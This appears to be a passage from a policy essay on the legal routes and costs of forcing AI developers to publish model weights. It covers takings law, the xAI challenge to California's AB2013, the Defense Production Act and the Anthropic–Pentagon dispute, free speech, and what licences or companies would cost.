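The law should say how a developer can claim payment. The court struck down the Massachusetts tobacco law because it gave companies no way to get compensation. The pesticide law survived because it sent disputes to an arbitrator and let companies sue the government for anything still owed. With such a procedure, a developer could contest the price but would have trouble stopping publication, so like Eli Whitney it would be disputing payment with a state that already had its invention.

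A compulsory licence would usually cost less, but it might not be free. *Monsanto* concerned both the public disclosure of secret studies and the agency's use of them on behalf of competitors, so keeping the weights confidential doesn't by itself avoid a taking. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that laws are safer when they send information to regulators and limit what they may publish. California's frontier model law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from their public reports.

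### xAI's lawsuit against California

The closest current case is a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI to a California law on disclosing training data. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that the law took trade secrets without compensation. The next day, xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

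On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret but found xAI's complaint too abstract. The company said that differences between developers' datasets matter to competition, but did not claim that its own data or cleaning methods were unusual.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force. Its decision will cover only whether to suspend the law for now.

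The March ruling gives little support to a law that would force developers to publish their weights. xAI lost at this stage because it didn't identify a secret that the summary would reveal. A developer ordered to publish its weights could identify the exact file, show how it protects it and estimate what it earns from it. The California law also covers models released since 2022, and Hattingh thinks this weakens the state's argument that companies accept disclosure as a condition of entering the market. A publication law that covered existing models would have the same weakness.

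### Is half a company's stock a tax?

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of the companies' stock and leave the weights secret. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that this is plainly a taking, because stock is private property and seizing even part of it counts. In 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on a small part of her roof. Somin thinks calling the measure a tax makes no difference, because one of its main aims is control of the companies. If the label were enough, the government could take over anyone's house and call it a tax payable in land rights.

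Supporters can answer that courts almost never treat a tax as a taking, however heavy it is. The Supreme Court said in 1916 that the Fifth Amendment does not limit the taxing power unless a tax is so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. Congress first taxed companies on the value of their stock that same year. If the companies paid the new tax by issuing shares to the public fund, shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

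This answer is respectable, and Somin concedes that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear. But the old stock tax was about 0.1 per cent, and companies paid it in money. The raisin case also suggests that courts are stricter when the government demands particular property than when it imposes an equal financial burden. Letting companies pay in cash would strengthen the bill's legal position, but none of them could raise half its own value. Another obstacle is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and in 2024 the Supreme Court deliberately left open how that rule applies to taxes on wealth. The bill would probably lose before the present Court, though less certainly than Somin suggests.

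Somin thinks the government could more easily defend getting shares through subsidies or regulatory pressure, as the Trump administration has done with other companies, though he objects to that too. Such pressure is harder to challenge in court partly because the company has formally agreed.

### The Defense Production Act

People who assume that the president can already take over a model usually cite the Defense Production Act of 1950. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains which of its powers remain. The president can make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, though no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also lets the government provide subsidies and loans, make purchases, and demand information from companies. President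 Biden used the Act in 2023 to require reports on powerful models and on who held their weights. Another section protects companies from competition law when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, which is close to what the leading laboratories now want.

The Defense Production Act's general power to seize property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Spencer Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the Act would therefore need a new law, and would also have to address the Takings Clause.

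The government came close to testing the Act on AI in early 2026. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until that Friday to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if the company refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs.

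Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether an order is legal depends on what the government demands. An order for the existing Claude service, to be filled ahead of other customers' orders, would be close to the Act's normal use. An order for the same service without Anthropic's restrictions is harder to justify, because Anthropic could say it doesn't sell such a product. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder still to justify, because the company would have to make something new.

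Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply chain label. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act. As a result, no court had to decide what the Act permits.

The label led to two conflicting rulings because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and blocked the president's ban. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that a restricted model might stop working during a military operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and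 upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for further review on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

Even if the Pentagon had used the Act and won, nobody outside the government would have received Claude's weights. The Act's power to put government orders first directs goods or services to a particular buyer, who pays for them. Publishing the weights would involve no buyer and would end the seller's business in the product. The Commerce Department's rules also normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and the leading developers don't sell copies of their best models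 to the public. A president could try to stretch the Act's allocation power to cover publication, but courts would probably want much clearer language from Congress.

### Weights and free speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them, so a developer might argue that compulsory publication is compelled speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a case about encryption software, in which an appeals court declined to count code as speech if only a computer can read it. That ruling isn't binding, and Mark and Scher were writing about laws that restrict the release of models. If they are right, the First Amendment would be little obstacle to ordering developers to publish weights or to keep dangerous ones secret.

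An order to write something is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In xAI's case, Judge Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech, but still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. If a law required developers to publish both the weights and a full account of how they made them, the free speech challenge to the account might therefore be stronger than the challenge to the weights.

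### Asking a court to open a model

No court appears to have ordered a developer to publish a model's weights. Elon Musk asked for something close to that in February 2024, when he sued OpenAI, which he had helped found as a non-profit, in a California state court. He claimed that its founders had agreed to develop AI openly for the benefit of humanity, and he asked the judge to make OpenAI follow its earlier practice of making its research and technology available to the public. Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June 2024, before the court ruled on the request. He sued again in federal court that August, and by January 2026 he was seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft.

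Even if Musk had won everything in his original claim, the precedent would have been narrow, because his case depended on promises he said OpenAI had made to him. Most developers have made no such promises. A court would also have had to decide whether "technology" included the weights of every model.

When someone has trained a model on material they had no right to use, American authorities have more often considered destroying the model than publishing it. *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, asked the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Publishing a model would be a strange remedy for the people whose material was used, because it would spread that material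 further.

### A licence, a model and a company

The cost of intervention depends heavily on what the government buys. Companies have paid for non-exclusive licences to models, though not to the best ones. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $620 million to license the models of Inflection, an AI start-up, and hired most of its staff. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders it hired. Both prices probably include a large sum for the people hired.

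Nobody has sold the right to publish a leading closed model, so its price has to be estimated from lost earnings. A whole company is easier to price when its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since 19 November 2026. They rose 17% on the first day, giving the company a value of roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

| What the government would buy | Approximate price | Basis |
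|---|---|---|
| A non-exclusive licence to a start-up's models | $0.6 billion to $2.7 billion | Microsoft's and Google's deals, which also brought staff |
| Publication of one frontier model after six months | $3.6 billion | Lost earnings in the earlier example |
| Publication of one frontier model at launch | $7.2 billion | Lost earnings in the earlier example |
| Half of Anthropic | $875 billion | Half its value after the first day of trading |
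| All of Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | Its value after the first day of trading |

Anthropic's value is about 240 times the price of publishing the example model at launch. The current weights will bring in substantial revenue for perhaps a year, but investors are paying for profits they expect over many years, mostly from models that don't exist yet. They also get a share of the company's staff knowledge, computing contracts, customers and cash.

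Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the year to September. If publishing all its current models cost it three-quarters of that revenue for a year, it would lose about $26 billion, or 1.5% of the company's value. If revenue would otherwise have tripled, the loss would be $79 billion, or 4.5%. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic would no longer pay to serve the customers who left. But if investors took the order to mean the government would publish every later model too, the shares could fall much further.

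Company values also change too quickly to serve as a price for weights. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's value as $380 billion in February, less than a quarter of its value in November. The value rose by about $250 billion on the first day of trading alone, though the weights did not change that day.

A government that wants only to open one model would therefore waste most of its money by buying the company. The higher price makes sense only if the government also wants control of future models or a share of their profits. A friendly takeover would cost more than $1.75 trillion, because buyers usually have to offer shareholders more than the market price. Even $1.75 trillion is about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

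### Orders end at the border

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because their headquarters, most of their leading researchers and much of their equipment are in the United States. Moving the weights abroad wouldn't help them much, because a court can order a company to hand over a file it controls in another country. But the law couldn't make Moonshot or Z.ai publish anything, and it might lead the founders of the next laboratory to start it outside the United States.

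Other governments have less power over American developers. The European Union could require developers to publish their weights before selling AI services in Europe, but a developer could leave that market instead. If a developer earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe and publishing would cost it three-quarters of its worldwide revenue, it would lose less by leaving. Its European customers would then have neither the service nor the weights.

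A government that buys out a patent can limit the purchase to its own territory. When France made the daguerreotype free in 1839, Daguerre's agent had just patented it in England, where photographers still had to pay. But a government can't publish model weights in only one country. If the US government paid $7.2 billion to publish a model, American taxpayers would pay the whole amount, while users and rival developers everywhere could download it for free.

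Publication would also put the model beyond American export controls. The Biden administration briefly put some model weights on the list of controlled exports, but Lawfare notes that President Trump rescinded the rule. LawAI explains that posting unpublished data online can count as an export, but that software the public can freely obtain is generally outside the controls. A publication law would therefore have to override any export restriction on the same model, and officials could not usefully restore the restriction later.

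Foreign governments would have no vote on the release. If the model helped criminals attack a hospital in Kenya or a power company in Brazil, those countries would have to deal with the damage.
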